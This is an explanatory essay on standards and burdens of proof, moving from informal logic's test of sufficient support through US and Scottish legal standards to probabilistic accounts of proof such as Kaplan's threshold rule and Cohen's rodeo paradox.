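# Standards and burdens of proof as models of when an argument gives enough support

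## What does it mean for an argument to give enough support?

A standard of proof sets how strong the case for a claim must be before anyone may accept the claim. A burden of proof determines which side must make that case, and therefore which side loses if the case falls short. Both ideas come from the courtroom, where a judge or jury has to reach a decision even when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Philosophers and computer scientists who study argument have borrowed them because readers outside court face much the same difficulty. A reader who finds nothing false in an argument still has to decide whether it is good enough.

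This question has received the most attention in informal logic, the study of reasoning as people practise it in public debate, medicine, law and private conversation. The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair gave the field its best-known measure of a good argument in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The premises, which are the reasons an arguer gives, must each be acceptable, they must be relevant to the conclusion, and together they must be sufficient for it. According to *Formalizing Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon, 2015), Johnson and Blair wanted these tests to replace the traditional test of soundness. A sound argument has true premises and is deductively valid, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Many arguments that people sensibly rely on every day are not sound in this sense.

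The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry defines all three tests. A premise is acceptable if it is true or, where truth is hard to ascribe (moral claims are the usual example), if it is reasonable. Premises are relevant if they give any support at all to the conclusion, and sufficient if they give "enough support to warrant its acceptance". Relevance is fairly easy to check, since a reader only has to find some support, but the definition of sufficiency doesn't specify how much support is enough.

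Each test has a matching fault. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, a review of Blair's collected papers, lists these faults as irrelevant reason, problematic premise and hasty conclusion. But a critic who calls a conclusion hasty must already have some idea of how much evidence the arguer needed. An argument in a logic textbook by Patrick Hurley concludes that it would be safe to pet the little dog coming towards us because most dogs are friendly and pose no threat to people who pet them. Two walkers can agree that this premise is true and relevant but disagree about whether it gives enough support, so that one strokes the dog while the other, who is holding a toddler's hand, keeps walking.

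Informal logicians know about the weakness. In *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense*, Šuster (2018) calls cogency, the field's term for the overall quality of an argument, a "loose evaluative concept", though he thinks the three tests capture it best. Walton and Gordon report Johnson's remark that sufficiency has received the least attention of the three. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair reviewed the tests after thirty years of criticism and concluded that they still have a place, but in much-modified roles.

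### Who must show it, and how much

The burden of proof and the standard of proof are easy to confuse, because both come up when somebody says "you haven't proved that". An imagined dispute over a rental deposit shows the difference. A landlord keeps 200 euros of the deposit because, she says, the tenant burned the kitchen worktop. The tenant answers that the burn was there when he moved in.

Suppose first that nobody has any evidence. The money still has to go to someone. The tenant gets his 200 euros back if the landlord has to show that the tenant did the damage, and the landlord keeps the money if the tenant has to show that the worktop was already burned. This duty to show something is the burden of proof, and here it decides the case regardless of how much evidence would be enough.

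Suppose the landlord still has the burden of proof, but now has an unsigned inventory from the day the tenant moved in that lists the kitchen as in "good condition". A friend who only wants to know which story is better supported will probably side with her, but a friend who wants every serious doubt removed will not, because whoever filled in the form may have missed a burn behind the kettle. The friends reach different results because they apply different standards to the same evidence, with the burden on the same person.

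Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, and Thomas Gordon, a computer scientist, package the two together. In their paper *Jumping to a Conclusion* (2009), which is now in Hundleby's collection *The Douglas Walton Reader* (2024), they divide a reasoned discussion into an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. At the opening the parties settle which thesis each of them has to prove, and also how strong an argument must be to count as proof of it. At the close somebody checks whether either side got there. The packaging is convenient, but as the deposit quarrel shows, one setting can change while the other stays put. (Lawyers divide the burden further, and have a whole ladder of standards that runs up to proof beyond reasonable doubt.)

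### Arguments that hold until something defeats them

We need standards of proof because most ordinary arguments neither prove their conclusions outright nor fail. They are defeasible, which means that their premises support the conclusion, but new information can remove that support even if every premise remains true.

In *Jumping to a Conclusion*, Walton and Gordon discuss a suspected spy, Mr X. The security service has searched his record and found no breach of security and no contact with foreign agents, so, the argument goes, he is not a spy. This is an argument from a lack of evidence, which logic textbooks have traditionally listed as a fallacy. Walton and Gordon think it can be perfectly reasonable, provided one further premise is true, that a search like this one would probably have turned something up if Mr X were a spy. The conclusion can still be false, as the case of Kim Philby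 shows, who worked for Soviet intelligence through most of his career in the British service. The argument gets stronger as the search gets deeper, so the reader still has to decide how deep a search must be for the argument to give enough support.

The philosopher John Pollock named the two main forms of defeat, rebutters and undercutters. A rebutter is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutter is a reason to doubt the step from the premises to the conclusion. In Walton and Gordon's example of an undercutter, Bob has acid indigestion and concludes that he should take a certain medicine, because it would treat the indigestion and he values his health. Alice then finds a warning about gastrointestinal bleeding on the bottle. Reasoning from a goal to an action has an exception for side effects that damage the value at stake, and the warning is grounds for thinking that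 the exception applies. Bob's argument stops supporting its conclusion until he has a reply.

One could equally read Alice's warning as a reason against taking the medicine, which would make it a rebutter. The distinction matters because a successful undercutter removes Bob's argument from consideration, whereas with a rebutter his argument still counts and someone has to weigh relief against risk.

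### What there is to weigh

People need to know how many reasons they have before they can weigh them, and they can't find out by counting premises, because some premises are linked, meaning that they support the conclusion only in combination. Walton and Gordon borrow an example from Walton's earlier work: a traveller wants to get to Leiden, and the Maaldrift is the way to Leiden, so the traveller should take the Maaldrift. The fact about the road gives no reason to go anywhere without the goal, and the goal doesn't favour this road over another without the fact about the road. The two premises therefore form a single argument, which fails if an opponent defeats either of them.

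Convergent reasons each support the conclusion on their own. Someone might hold that the death penalty is wrong both because there is not enough evidence that it deters crime and because there are better ways of dealing with violent crime. If someone else refutes the point about deterrence, the other point still supports the conclusion.

Adding up convergent reasons makes sense only when they are independent of each other. Walton and Gordon consider an objector's example of a foreigner who holds two different certificates in English. Either certificate alone is a good reason to believe that she can communicate in English, but once a reader knows about one, the other may add almost nothing, because both are evidence of the same ability. Walton and Gordon leave it to whoever weighs the reasons to avoid counting the same thing twice.

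Reasons can also point in opposite directions. Informal logicians call an argument that includes reasons on both sides a conductive argument, a term from the philosopher Carl Wellman. In his 1971 example, a parent should take their son to a film even though the lawn needs cutting, because the film is ideal for children and will be gone by tomorrow. In Walton and Gordon's analysis, the outcome depends on whether the audience, the people the arguer wants to convince, care more about family than about the garden, not on there being two reasons for going and one against.

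Not everyone accepts this way of reaching a conclusion, and some in the field dismiss talk of "balancing" as mere metaphor. Jonathan Adler went further in 2013 and argued that conductive arguments are impossible, because their reasons are supposed to be non-conclusive. He added that Wellman had never explained what "conclusive" means. Blair replied that Adler had misread the term. Walton and Gordon respond by distinguishing two senses of it. In the stronger sense, a conclusive argument establishes its conclusion so firmly that nobody will ever need to retract it. In the weaker sense, it lets people draw the conclusion now and build on it, though they might have to revise it later. The lawn argument can be conclusive only in the weaker sense. That seems to be all the parent needs, but it raises the question of how much the reasons on one side must outweigh those on the other.

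### Sufficiency as meeting a standard

In *Jumping to a Conclusion*, Walton and Gordon use the standard of proof to explain errors in which an arguer reaches a conclusion too early. The most basic error is to argue from premises that do not provide enough evidence, which they describe as a failure to meet the standard of proof that the discussion calls for. They point out that an argument can therefore meet one standard but not another. It also follows that an argument that falls short is not necessarily fallacious, since it may just be weak and need more evidence.

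The little dog fits this account well. Walton and Gordon observe that the standard may go up when somebody could get hurt, and they trace the thought to a rule in Catholic moral theology called tutiorism: when in doubt, and when there is danger, act on the safer view. The walker with the toddler is holding the claim "it is safe to pet this dog" to a higher standard than the walker who bends down. Both may be reasoning correctly from the standard they have adopted. (If the dog turns out to look like a pit bull, that is another matter. New evidence has come in, and both of them should take it into account.)

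By 2015 the idea had become a general proposal. Walton and Gordon write that an argument is sufficient if it fulfils the burden of proof on its conclusion, and that the standard of proof for that conclusion determines how much support this requires. They built the proposal into a computer program named Carneades, after an ancient Greek sceptic who held that no argument puts its conclusion beyond all doubt. Under their proposal, such a sceptic can still call an argument good enough if its conclusion meets the standard that applies to it.

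The proposal makes sufficiency depend on the state of the debate as well as on the argument itself. On the original test, a reader seems able to judge sufficiency from the premises and the conclusion alone. On Walton and Gordon's version, the reader also has to know what opponents have said. A sufficient argument can therefore become insufficient when someone raises a strong objection, even if its wording stays the same. This is surely right for defeasible arguments, but it means that we can't fully answer whether an argument is sufficient without specifying the opposing arguments and the standard of proof.

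Walton and Gordon's model also leaves the choice of standard open. They tie the standard to the type of discussion, and in their program the user picks one from a menu. If the user picks nothing, the program requires only that the case for the claim outweigh the case against it. In an earlier conference version, *How to formalize informal logic* (2013), they concede that the standards suited to everyday conversation may not match exactly the legal ones they used as models. Two readers who are free to choose different standards can go on disagreeing about what is enough, but they can at least find out that this is the source of their disagreement.

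### An example: should octopus farming be banned?

In an invented example, a language model answers a user's question by arguing that governments should ban octopus farming, because octopuses can suffer, farming would cause them severe distress, and nobody may impose severe suffering for a food that people can do without.

The three premises are linked. If octopuses cannot suffer, the other two premises give no reason for a ban, and the facts about octopuses give no reason for one to a reader who rejects the moral rule. The argument is also defeasible, at least if the moral rule is taken to hold normally rather than without exception. One obvious exception is a farming method that avoids the distress. Someone who showed that such a method exists would undercut the argument. A ban might still be right for some other reason, but these premises would no longer support it.

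The argument against a ban is that it takes away livelihoods and limits freedom. This is a rebutter, since it is a reason not to ban octopus farming even if everything the model wrote about octopuses is correct. Livelihoods and freedom are convergent reasons, as each would count against a ban without the other, but treating them as one argument keeps the example small.

Suppose two evaluators, who may be people or AI systems, read the model's text. Both accept all three premises. Neither knows of a farming method that avoids the distress, and both agree that the losses to farmers and to freedom are real. The first evaluator finds the case for the ban somewhat stronger than the case against and judges that the argument gives enough support. The second finds it stronger by the same amount, but thinks a government should have a clear margin before it outlaws a trade, and judges that the support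 is not enough. If they had only the original three tests, they could report that one of them finds the premises sufficient and the other doesn't. With a stated standard, they can see that they agree about the octopuses, the farmers and the balance between them, and disagree only about how large the margin has to be.

A third evaluator might use the first evaluator's standard and still answer "not enough", as the second does, because he cares more about livelihoods and less about octopuses than the first does. Stating the standard would not change his mind, because he disagrees about how much the reasons weigh.

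## What do the legal standards require, and who has to meet them?

The evaluators who disagreed about banning octopus farming had each chosen their own standard of proof. Jurors may not do that, because the law sets the standard for each kind of case, along with which side loses if the evidence falls short. Lawyers in common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose law grew out of English law) recognise four standards that matter here. American cases are the most useful for understanding them, because the US Supreme Court has explained several times why a particular kind of case calls for one standard rather than another.

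### The four standards

The weakest standard is a scintilla of evidence, meaning any evidence at all for a claim. Courts have used it to decide whether a claim may go to a jury, not who wins, and they set it so low to let the jurors weigh the evidence. Alabama kept this rule for civil lawsuits until 1987. Federal courts require more. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff (the person who brings a lawsuit) needs evidence on which a reasonable jury could find in their favour.

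To win an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff needs a preponderance of the evidence. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), Justice John Marshall Harlan preferred to read this as requiring the judge or jury to believe "that the existence of a fact is more probable than its nonexistence". A supplier who sues a customer over an unpaid bill has to meet this standard. Neither side deserves extra protection, because a mistake in the supplier's favour is about as bad as a mistake in the customer's. Harlan agreed with critics who objected to reading the standard as a comparison of how much evidence each side has handed in. If the supplier calls one shaky witness and the customer calls nobody, the supplier has more evidence, but a judge who doesn't believe the witness should still find for the customer.

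The next standard, clear and convincing evidence, is for civil cases in which somebody could lose more than money. Courts word it in several ways, usually combining "clear", "cogent", "unequivocal" and "convincing". In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court gave fraud as a typical example, since some states want to reduce the risk that a mistaken verdict will damage an honest person's reputation. The government also has to meet this standard to deport people or take away their citizenship.

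Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. According to the majority in *Winship*, people have asked for stronger proof in criminal cases since ancient times, but the phrase itself seems to date only from 1798. The majority justified the standard on the ground that a convicted person may go to prison and will certainly carry a stigma. Jurors do not have to rule out every conceivable doubt. In *Addington* the Court called the standard a compromise between what can be proved and what protects the accused. The standard is hard to define much more precisely. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure "the intensity of human belief".

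### Two ways of getting it wrong

Although the standards are vague, the choice between them can change a result, as it did in *Winship*. In 1967 a family court judge in New York found that a twelve-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook in a locker. State law required judges to decide such cases on a preponderance of the evidence. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not reach beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but said, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for eighteen months, and the authorities could extend his stay until he turned eighteen, for a total of six years.

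The Supreme Court reversed the decision. The majority held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, and that children who face years of confinement have this protection too. New York's highest court had suggested that there was only a "tenuous difference" between the two standards. The majority replied that the trial judge had seen a difference, since he conceded that he might not have made the same finding under the stricter standard. Three justices dissented. Hugo Black objected that the standard appears nowhere in the Constitution, while Warren Burger and Potter Stewart thought that more formality would damage the juvenile courts.

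Harlan agreed with the majority and added an argument about mistakes. A judge or jury can never know for certain what happened, he wrote, only form a belief about what probably happened, and some of these beliefs will be false. In a criminal trial, a false belief can lead to the conviction of an innocent person or to the acquittal of a guilty one. A lower standard makes the first mistake more common and the second less common. The choice of standard should therefore depend on how bad society thinks each mistake is. Harlan thought that the two are about equally bad in a dispute over money, but that it is far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. (Later writers turned this comparison into a formula.)

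Suppose ten boys come before the court, each on evidence as strong as that in *Winship*. Eight stole the money and two did not, but the judge cannot tell which. If she decides on a preponderance, she finds against all ten, including the two innocent boys. Requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt means she lets all ten go, including the eight thieves. Better evidence could prevent both kinds of mistake, but changing the standard only reduces one kind by increasing the other. So two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still want different standards, because they disagree about how bad it is to punish a child for something he didn't do.

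### Why commitment to a hospital gets the middle standard

Frank O'Neal Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when the police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At trial, he conceded that he was mentally ill but argued that there was no substantial reason to think him dangerous. The judge told the jurors to base their decision on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and they found that he needed to be in hospital. Addington appealed, arguing that the state should have had to meet the criminal standard. The Texas Supreme Court thought that even a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

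In *Addington*, the eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part unanimously rejected both positions. Burger, writing for the Court, argued that a preponderance gives too little protection. Everybody behaves oddly at times, and a jury might commit someone because of a few isolated incidents. A person locked up by mistake suffers much more than the state does when it fails to commit someone, so the two should not share the risk of a mistake equally.

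Burger then explained why the state did not have to meet the criminal standard. He argued that commitment is not a punishment, and that doctors, relatives and friends keep watching the patient and so have chances to correct a mistake. Someone with a debilitating illness who goes without treatment isn't really free either, so one cannot say that it is much better to release an ill person than to commit a healthy one. He also thought the question was different, because a criminal jury decides whether the accused did a particular thing, while a commitment jury decides what the facts mean, with the help of psychiatrists whose diagnoses are uncertain. Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous.

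This last reason goes beyond Harlan's comparison of mistakes. Burger worries that a standard nobody can meet determines the outcome of every case in advance, and that here it would keep people from treatment they badly need. But one could just as well conclude that if psychiatrists cannot tell who is dangerous, courts should be more reluctant to lock people up. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article about the case, defends the criminal standard for commitment. It argues that the lower standard harms patients' health and undermines public safety, and that the Court should have left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislators.

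The middle standard does not apply to every commitment. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to commit people indefinitely on a preponderance of the evidence if a criminal court had acquitted them on grounds of insanity. These patients lose as much liberty as Addington did, but the Court reasoned that they were less likely to be committed for mere eccentricity. A standard can therefore depend on how likely a mistake is as well as on how much harm it would do.

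Burger acknowledged that little was known about how the standards affect juries. He assumed that people understand the difference between the civil and criminal standards better than they understand the intermediate one, and he knew of no study that compared all three, though researchers have run some since. He still thought a higher standard was worth having, partly because it impresses on jurors how serious the decision is.

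### When the statute is silent

Judges usually start from a default standard rather than repeat this balancing in every case. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). EMD distributes food around Washington, D.C., and several of its sales representatives, who manage stock and take orders in grocery stores, sued for unpaid overtime. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 generally requires overtime pay beyond forty hours a week but exempts "outside salesmen", who mainly make sales and regularly work away from the employer's premises. The employer has to show that the exemption applies, but Congress never specified how strong the proof must be.

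The federal appeals court that covers Maryland was the only one to require clear and convincing evidence, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overruled it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that preponderance was already the default in American civil cases when Congress passed the Act, and still is. He considered three possible reasons to depart from it. Congress can write a higher standard into a statute. The Constitution can require one, as it does when a state wants to commit someone to a hospital or end a parent's rights. Courts have also raised the standard in a few unusual cases where the government takes drastic action against an individual, such as removing citizenship. None of these reasons covered a claim for overtime pay, so the default applied.

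The representatives argued for a higher standard because the public has an interest in fair wages and workers cannot sign away their right to overtime. Kavanaugh replied that the public also has an interest in ending discrimination at work, yet those cases use the preponderance standard. He also noted that accused people can give up their right to a trial by pleading guilty, even though criminal trials have the highest standard of proof. The representatives added that employers control much of the evidence and that workers may be poor, and Kavanaugh answered that both are true in discrimination cases too. The point about evidence has some merit, but it is arguably a better reason for making the employer prove the exemption, which the law already does, than for raising the standard of proof.

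Harlan's argument makes preponderance a sensible default for disputes over money. Kavanaugh declined to repeat that argument for each statute because he thought it would mean taking sides in a policy debate. A default is easy to apply consistently, but it can leave out differences that matter. For example, wrongly losing a month's overtime pay may hurt a poor worker far more than wrongly having to pay it would hurt the employer. Walton and Gordon's computer program starts from the same default.

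### One lawsuit, five burdens

So far "burden of proof" has meant the duty to prove something. Lawyers usually divide it into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion, and researchers who model legal argument, including Gordon and Walton, distinguish five burdens in all. The overtime dispute in *Carrera* illustrates these burdens from the complaint to the judgment.

The representatives first have the burden of claiming, which means that a court will not look into their pay unless they file a complaint alleging facts that, if true, would entitle them to overtime. They must allege that they worked for EMD for more than forty hours a week and that it did not pay them the overtime rate.

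EMD then has a burden of questioning. It must deny any allegation it wants to dispute, because a court treats any allegation the defendant leaves unanswered as admitted. EMD did not deny that the representatives had worked more than forty hours a week without overtime pay, so the dispute moved on to whether EMD had owed them overtime.

EMD argued that it owed them nothing because they were outside salesmen. This is an affirmative defence, which means that the defendant brings in a new fact that would defeat the claim even if everything in the complaint is true. Alice's warning about the medicine worked in a similar way, since she could accept that Bob had indigestion and that the medicine would treat it. An affirmative defence comes at a price. EMD is the defendant, but on the question of the exemption it has to do the proving. (Criminal law often treats self-defence differently, and asks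 the accused only to raise it.)

EMD's burden of production is to offer some evidence for the exemption, such as testimony about how the representatives spend their day. If it offers none, the judge can rule against it on this issue without weighing any evidence. The representatives would have had a burden of production on their hours if EMD had disputed those hours.

The burden of persuasion matters at the end of the trial. If the judge still cannot decide whether the representatives are outside salesmen, EMD loses on the exemption. The standard of proof also applies at this point, and it determines how convinced the judge must be before EMD wins. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, found that the representatives mainly carried out the terms of sales already made. He held that EMD had not proved the exemption by clear and convincing evidence and ordered it to pay.

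The tactical burden belongs to whichever side would lose if the trial stopped now. If an EMD manager testifies that the representatives regularly talked shopkeepers into bigger orders, and the judge believes him, EMD will probably win unless the representatives respond. If they then produce contracts in which the head offices of supermarket chains had already agreed what to buy, EMD will probably lose unless it finds new evidence, perhaps that the representatives spent most of their time in independent shops. The judge doesn't announce these changes, so each side's lawyers have to guess how the evidence looks so far and whether they can safely stop.

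Throughout this exchange, EMD keeps the burden of persuasion on the exemption, so it loses if the judge is undecided at the end, no matter who spoke last. People often say "the burden of proof has shifted" when an opponent has made a good point, but only the tactical burden moves back and forth like this. American discrimination law has a partial exception. Once an employee makes out a basic case, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision. This duty arises once, under a fixed rule, and the employee still has the burden of persuasion.

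### An unproven claim may still be true

When EMD lost at trial, the judge found only that its evidence that the representatives were outside salesmen did not meet a standard the Supreme Court later held was too high. He did not find that they weren't outside salesmen. The Supreme Court therefore left the lower courts to decide whether the same evidence met the lower standard, rather than declaring EMD the winner. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Carrera v. E.M.D. Sales, Inc* (2025) records that the case was back before the trial court by March 2025.

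The judge in *Winship* believed that the boy had probably taken the money. Under the standard that the Supreme Court imposed, he would have had to find in the boy's favour if he had a reasonable doubt, even though he thought the boy was probably guilty. The evaluator who wanted a clear margin before a government bans octopus farming is in a similar position. She has found that the argument does not give enough support for a ban, but she hasn't found that a ban would be wrong, and she thinks the case for it is stronger than the case against.

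Scottish law used to have a verdict whose name described this situation. A criminal court could find an accused person guilty, not guilty or "not proven". The last two were both acquittals, so the accused went free under either (STV News, *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials*). Both meant that the prosecution had failed to meet its standard, and neither required anybody to prove innocence. But a juror who suspects that the accused did it, yet has a reasonable doubt, may feel that "not proven" is a more honest answer than "not guilty". Having a second kind of acquittal made it easier to think that "not guilty" required proof of innocence.

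The Scottish Government, in *Abolition of not proven verdict*, argued that a system without the not proven verdict would be clearer, fairer and more transparent. Supporters of abolition also complained that no statute defined the verdict, that it denied complainers (alleged victims) closure, and that it left a stigma on people who were acquitted. In *Beyond doubt*, researchers drawing on a large mock-jury study and interviews with complainers called the verdict a historical accident. In The Week's *'Not proven' no longer*, researchers describe argumentative juries that chose it to end their discussions, so some juries seem not to have used it as a judgment about the evidence.

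In *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters*, the Law Society of Scotland opposed the reform because it feared more miscarriages of justice. Stuart Munro, who chairs its criminal law committee, said that Scotland was giving up a system with a proven record for one that no comparable country has tried. He objected mainly to the size of the majority needed to convict. Scottish juries have fifteen members, and until the reform a simple majority of eight could convict. Munro told *The Times* that other countries with only two verdicts require a unanimous or nearly unanimous jury to convict. The new law requires a two-thirds majority, so a Scottish jury can still convict when five of its members have serious doubts.

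The standard of proof sets how convinced each juror must be before voting guilty, and a separate voting rule sets how many guilty votes a conviction requires. If five out of fifteen jurors who heard the same evidence still have a reasonable doubt, one can question whether the group as a whole has met the standard. Supporters of the new rule can reply that requiring unanimity would let a single unreasonable juror block a conviction.

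The abolition of the "not proven" verdict is now in force. The Scottish Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2025, by 71 votes to 46, and the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025) received Royal Assent on 30 October. Section 65, in the part of the Act headed *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It leaves juries with two verdicts and allows them to convict only if at least ten of fifteen jurors agree. If illness or another problem reduces the jury, conviction requires ten of fourteen, nine of thirteen or eight of twelve. Section 66, in the same part, removes the "not proven" verdict from trials without a jury.

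Some trials already under way in the new year stayed under the old system. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the two-verdict system covers jury trials in which the indictment, the formal statement of the charges, had not been read to the jury before 1 January. It is too early to tell whether the reform has led to more or fewer wrongful convictions. In *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026), which reviews the law as of June 2026, the WS Society noted that the reform's practical effects had not yet been fully assessed.

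## Is a standard of proof a probability?

Justice Harlan described the civil standard in terms of what is more probable, and argued that the choice of standard should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Legal probabilists combine these ideas. They think every standard of proof is a probability threshold, and that the harm from each kind of mistake determines where the threshold lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* entry gives typical figures of just over 0.5 for preponderance of the evidence, 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

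### Where the threshold comes from

John Kaplan, an American law professor, worked out the rule in a 1968 article. Let P be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Anyone who accepts the claim makes a mistake if it is false, and the probability of that is 1 − P. If A is the cost of this false acceptance, the expected cost of accepting is (1 − P) × A. Anyone who rejects the claim makes a mistake if it is true, so if R is the cost of a false rejection, the expected cost of rejecting is P × R. It is better to accept the claim when accepting has the lower expected cost:

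(1 − P) × A < P × R

Adding P × A to both sides gives A < P × (A + R), and therefore:

P > A / (A + R)

The probability has to exceed the harm of a false acceptance divided by the sum of the harms of a false acceptance and a false rejection. *The Uncertainty of Proof* applies the same reasoning to a jury, where A is the harm of convicting an innocent person and R is the harm of acquitting a guilty one.

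If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A threshold of 0.75 for clear and convincing evidence implies that a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* suggest one reason the two mistakes are closer to equally bad in civil cases. After an accident, somebody has to bear the loss, and if a court refuses compensation, the injured person bears it, whereas a criminal court that is unsure can punish nobody.

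Suppose a court treats convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is above about 0.91. The number of guilty people it frees for each innocent person it convicts still depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that come to court, and need not be ten. If a hundred defendants each have a 0.95 probability of guilt, the court convicts them all, including about five who are innocent, and frees no guilty people. If each has a 0.9 probability of guilt, the court acquits them all, including about ninety who are guilty.

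Kaplan's rule also implies that the threshold should vary with the crime, and even with the defendant, because the harm done by a wrong verdict varies with them. He gave this as one reason for not telling jurors a number. As the MIT notes point out, he does not seem to have applied this idea consistently. He wanted jurors to know about mandatory minimum sentences, which affect how much harm a conviction does, but he approved of keeping a defendant's criminal record from them, although the record affects the calculation too.

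### Sufficiency as a rise in probability

The same idea applies to arguments outside court. *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency* (Godden and Zenker, 2016) translates the tests of informal logic into probabilities. A reason is relevant to a claim if it makes the claim more probable. It is sufficient if it raises the claim's probability from below a threshold to that threshold or higher. The threshold depends on the context and may lie below 0.5 when ignoring an improbable danger would be very harmful, which fits Kaplan's rule.

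On this account, whether a reason is sufficient depends partly on what the reader believed beforehand. A reader who already thought the little dog was probably friendly needs less persuading than one who has just been bitten by another dog, even if both apply the same threshold.

Godden and Zenker use their account to criticise the common practice of testing each reason for sufficiency on its own. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.17, and a reader learns of four independent reasons for it. Each reason has a probability of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false, so each is only weak evidence. The probability of the claim rises to about 0.25 after the first reason, 0.36 after the second, 0.49 after the third and 0.61 after the fourth. A reader who dismissed each reason in turn as insufficient would stay at 0.17 and miss a case that meets the preponderance standard of more than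 0.5. Readers should therefore use sufficiency to decide whether to accept the conclusion, not whether to take a reason into account.

### The spectator who may have paid

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a famous difficulty for probabilists in 1977. In his example, the organisers of a rodeo know that 1,000 people watched it and that only 499 paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. They sue a randomly chosen spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, which passes the civil threshold, yet few people think a court should hold him liable. If it did, the organisers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators and collect a second fee from the 499 who had paid.

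A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a later example by Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, while one takes no part. A prisoner picked at random has a 0.99 probability of guilt, but it still seems wrong to convict him on that alone.

Some probabilists think we should convict him, or at least distrust our reluctance. Eyewitnesses often make mistakes, so a court that prefers an unreliable witness to a reliable statistic will get more cases wrong. Some American appeal courts have also allowed convictions that rest on little more than a DNA match from a database search, which is largely statistical evidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few scholars defend this position. Others argue that a court should lower its estimate when the evidence is thin, since a plaintiff who offers only a statistic may have avoided looking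 for anything better. That could be right about a plaintiff who didn't look, but the rodeo organisers have no better evidence to find.

### Two elements at 0.6

Cohen's other well-known objection concerns claims with several elements. Suppose a pedestrian suing a cyclist must prove both that he rode carelessly and that his carelessness caused her injury, and she proves each element to a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. She has met the standard on each element, which would arguably be enough for a common-law court, yet at least one element is probably false.

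A probabilist could require the whole claim to have a probability above 0.5. Two equally probable, independent elements would then each need about 0.71, and three would need about 0.79. The pedestrian's claim would become harder to prove whenever lawmakers divided the same wrong into more elements. The problem is smaller if the elements tend to occur together, and their joint probability could then be as high as 0.6.

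Linked premises create the same difficulty outside court. If each of the three premises about octopus farming has a probability of 0.8, and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only about 0.51. An evaluator who checks them one at a time and finds each quite probable may not notice how weak the combination is. (This isn't the probability that a ban is right, because there may be other reasons for one.)

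### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, think courts don't use probability thresholds. Under their theory of relative plausibility, which they defended again in 2019, judges and jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation in which the accused is guilty and none in which he is innocent.

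At the rodeo, "he climbed the fence" and "he paid at the gate" explain the spectator's presence about equally well, so the organisers lose. This reasoning works only if the head count doesn't affect how plausible each explanation is. That assumption is harder to defend in the prison yard, where "he joined in" seems a much better guess than "he was the one who stood aside".

Relative plausibility also seems to help the injured pedestrian, because the court compares her whole story with the cyclist's without multiplying probabilities. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* counts this among the theory's advantages, along with its closeness to ordinary reasoning. But Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, deny that the theory avoids the conjunction problem. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, agrees that the problem affects both relative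 plausibility and probabilism, though she doesn't think it seriously threatens the accuracy of either. The pedestrian's story may be the best one before the court and still be more likely false than true. Allen and Pardo can accept this result, but then a court that follows their theory will sometimes hold people liable for things they probably didn't do.

### Comparing probabilities and likelihoods

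Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, keeps the probabilities but drops the fixed threshold of 0.5. The pedestrian wins if her account is more probable than each rival. Her account has a probability of 0.36, which is higher than that of any of the three rivals: the cyclist was careless but didn't cause the injury (0.24), he caused it but wasn't careless (0.24), or he was neither careless nor the cause (0.16).

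Rafal Urbaniak objects that this depends on splitting the defence into three. If the cyclist is allowed to answer that at least one element is missing, without saying which, his account has a probability of 0.64 and he wins. He doesn't have the burden of persuasion, so it is hard to see why he should have to specify one.

In the rodeo case, the organisers would win a comparison of probabilities by 0.501 to 0.499, so Cheng compares likelihoods instead. The likelihood of a claim is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. The organisers could present the same head count against any spectator, whether or not he had paid, so on this view the count is just as probable if he paid as if he didn't, and it gives the court no reason to favour either side.

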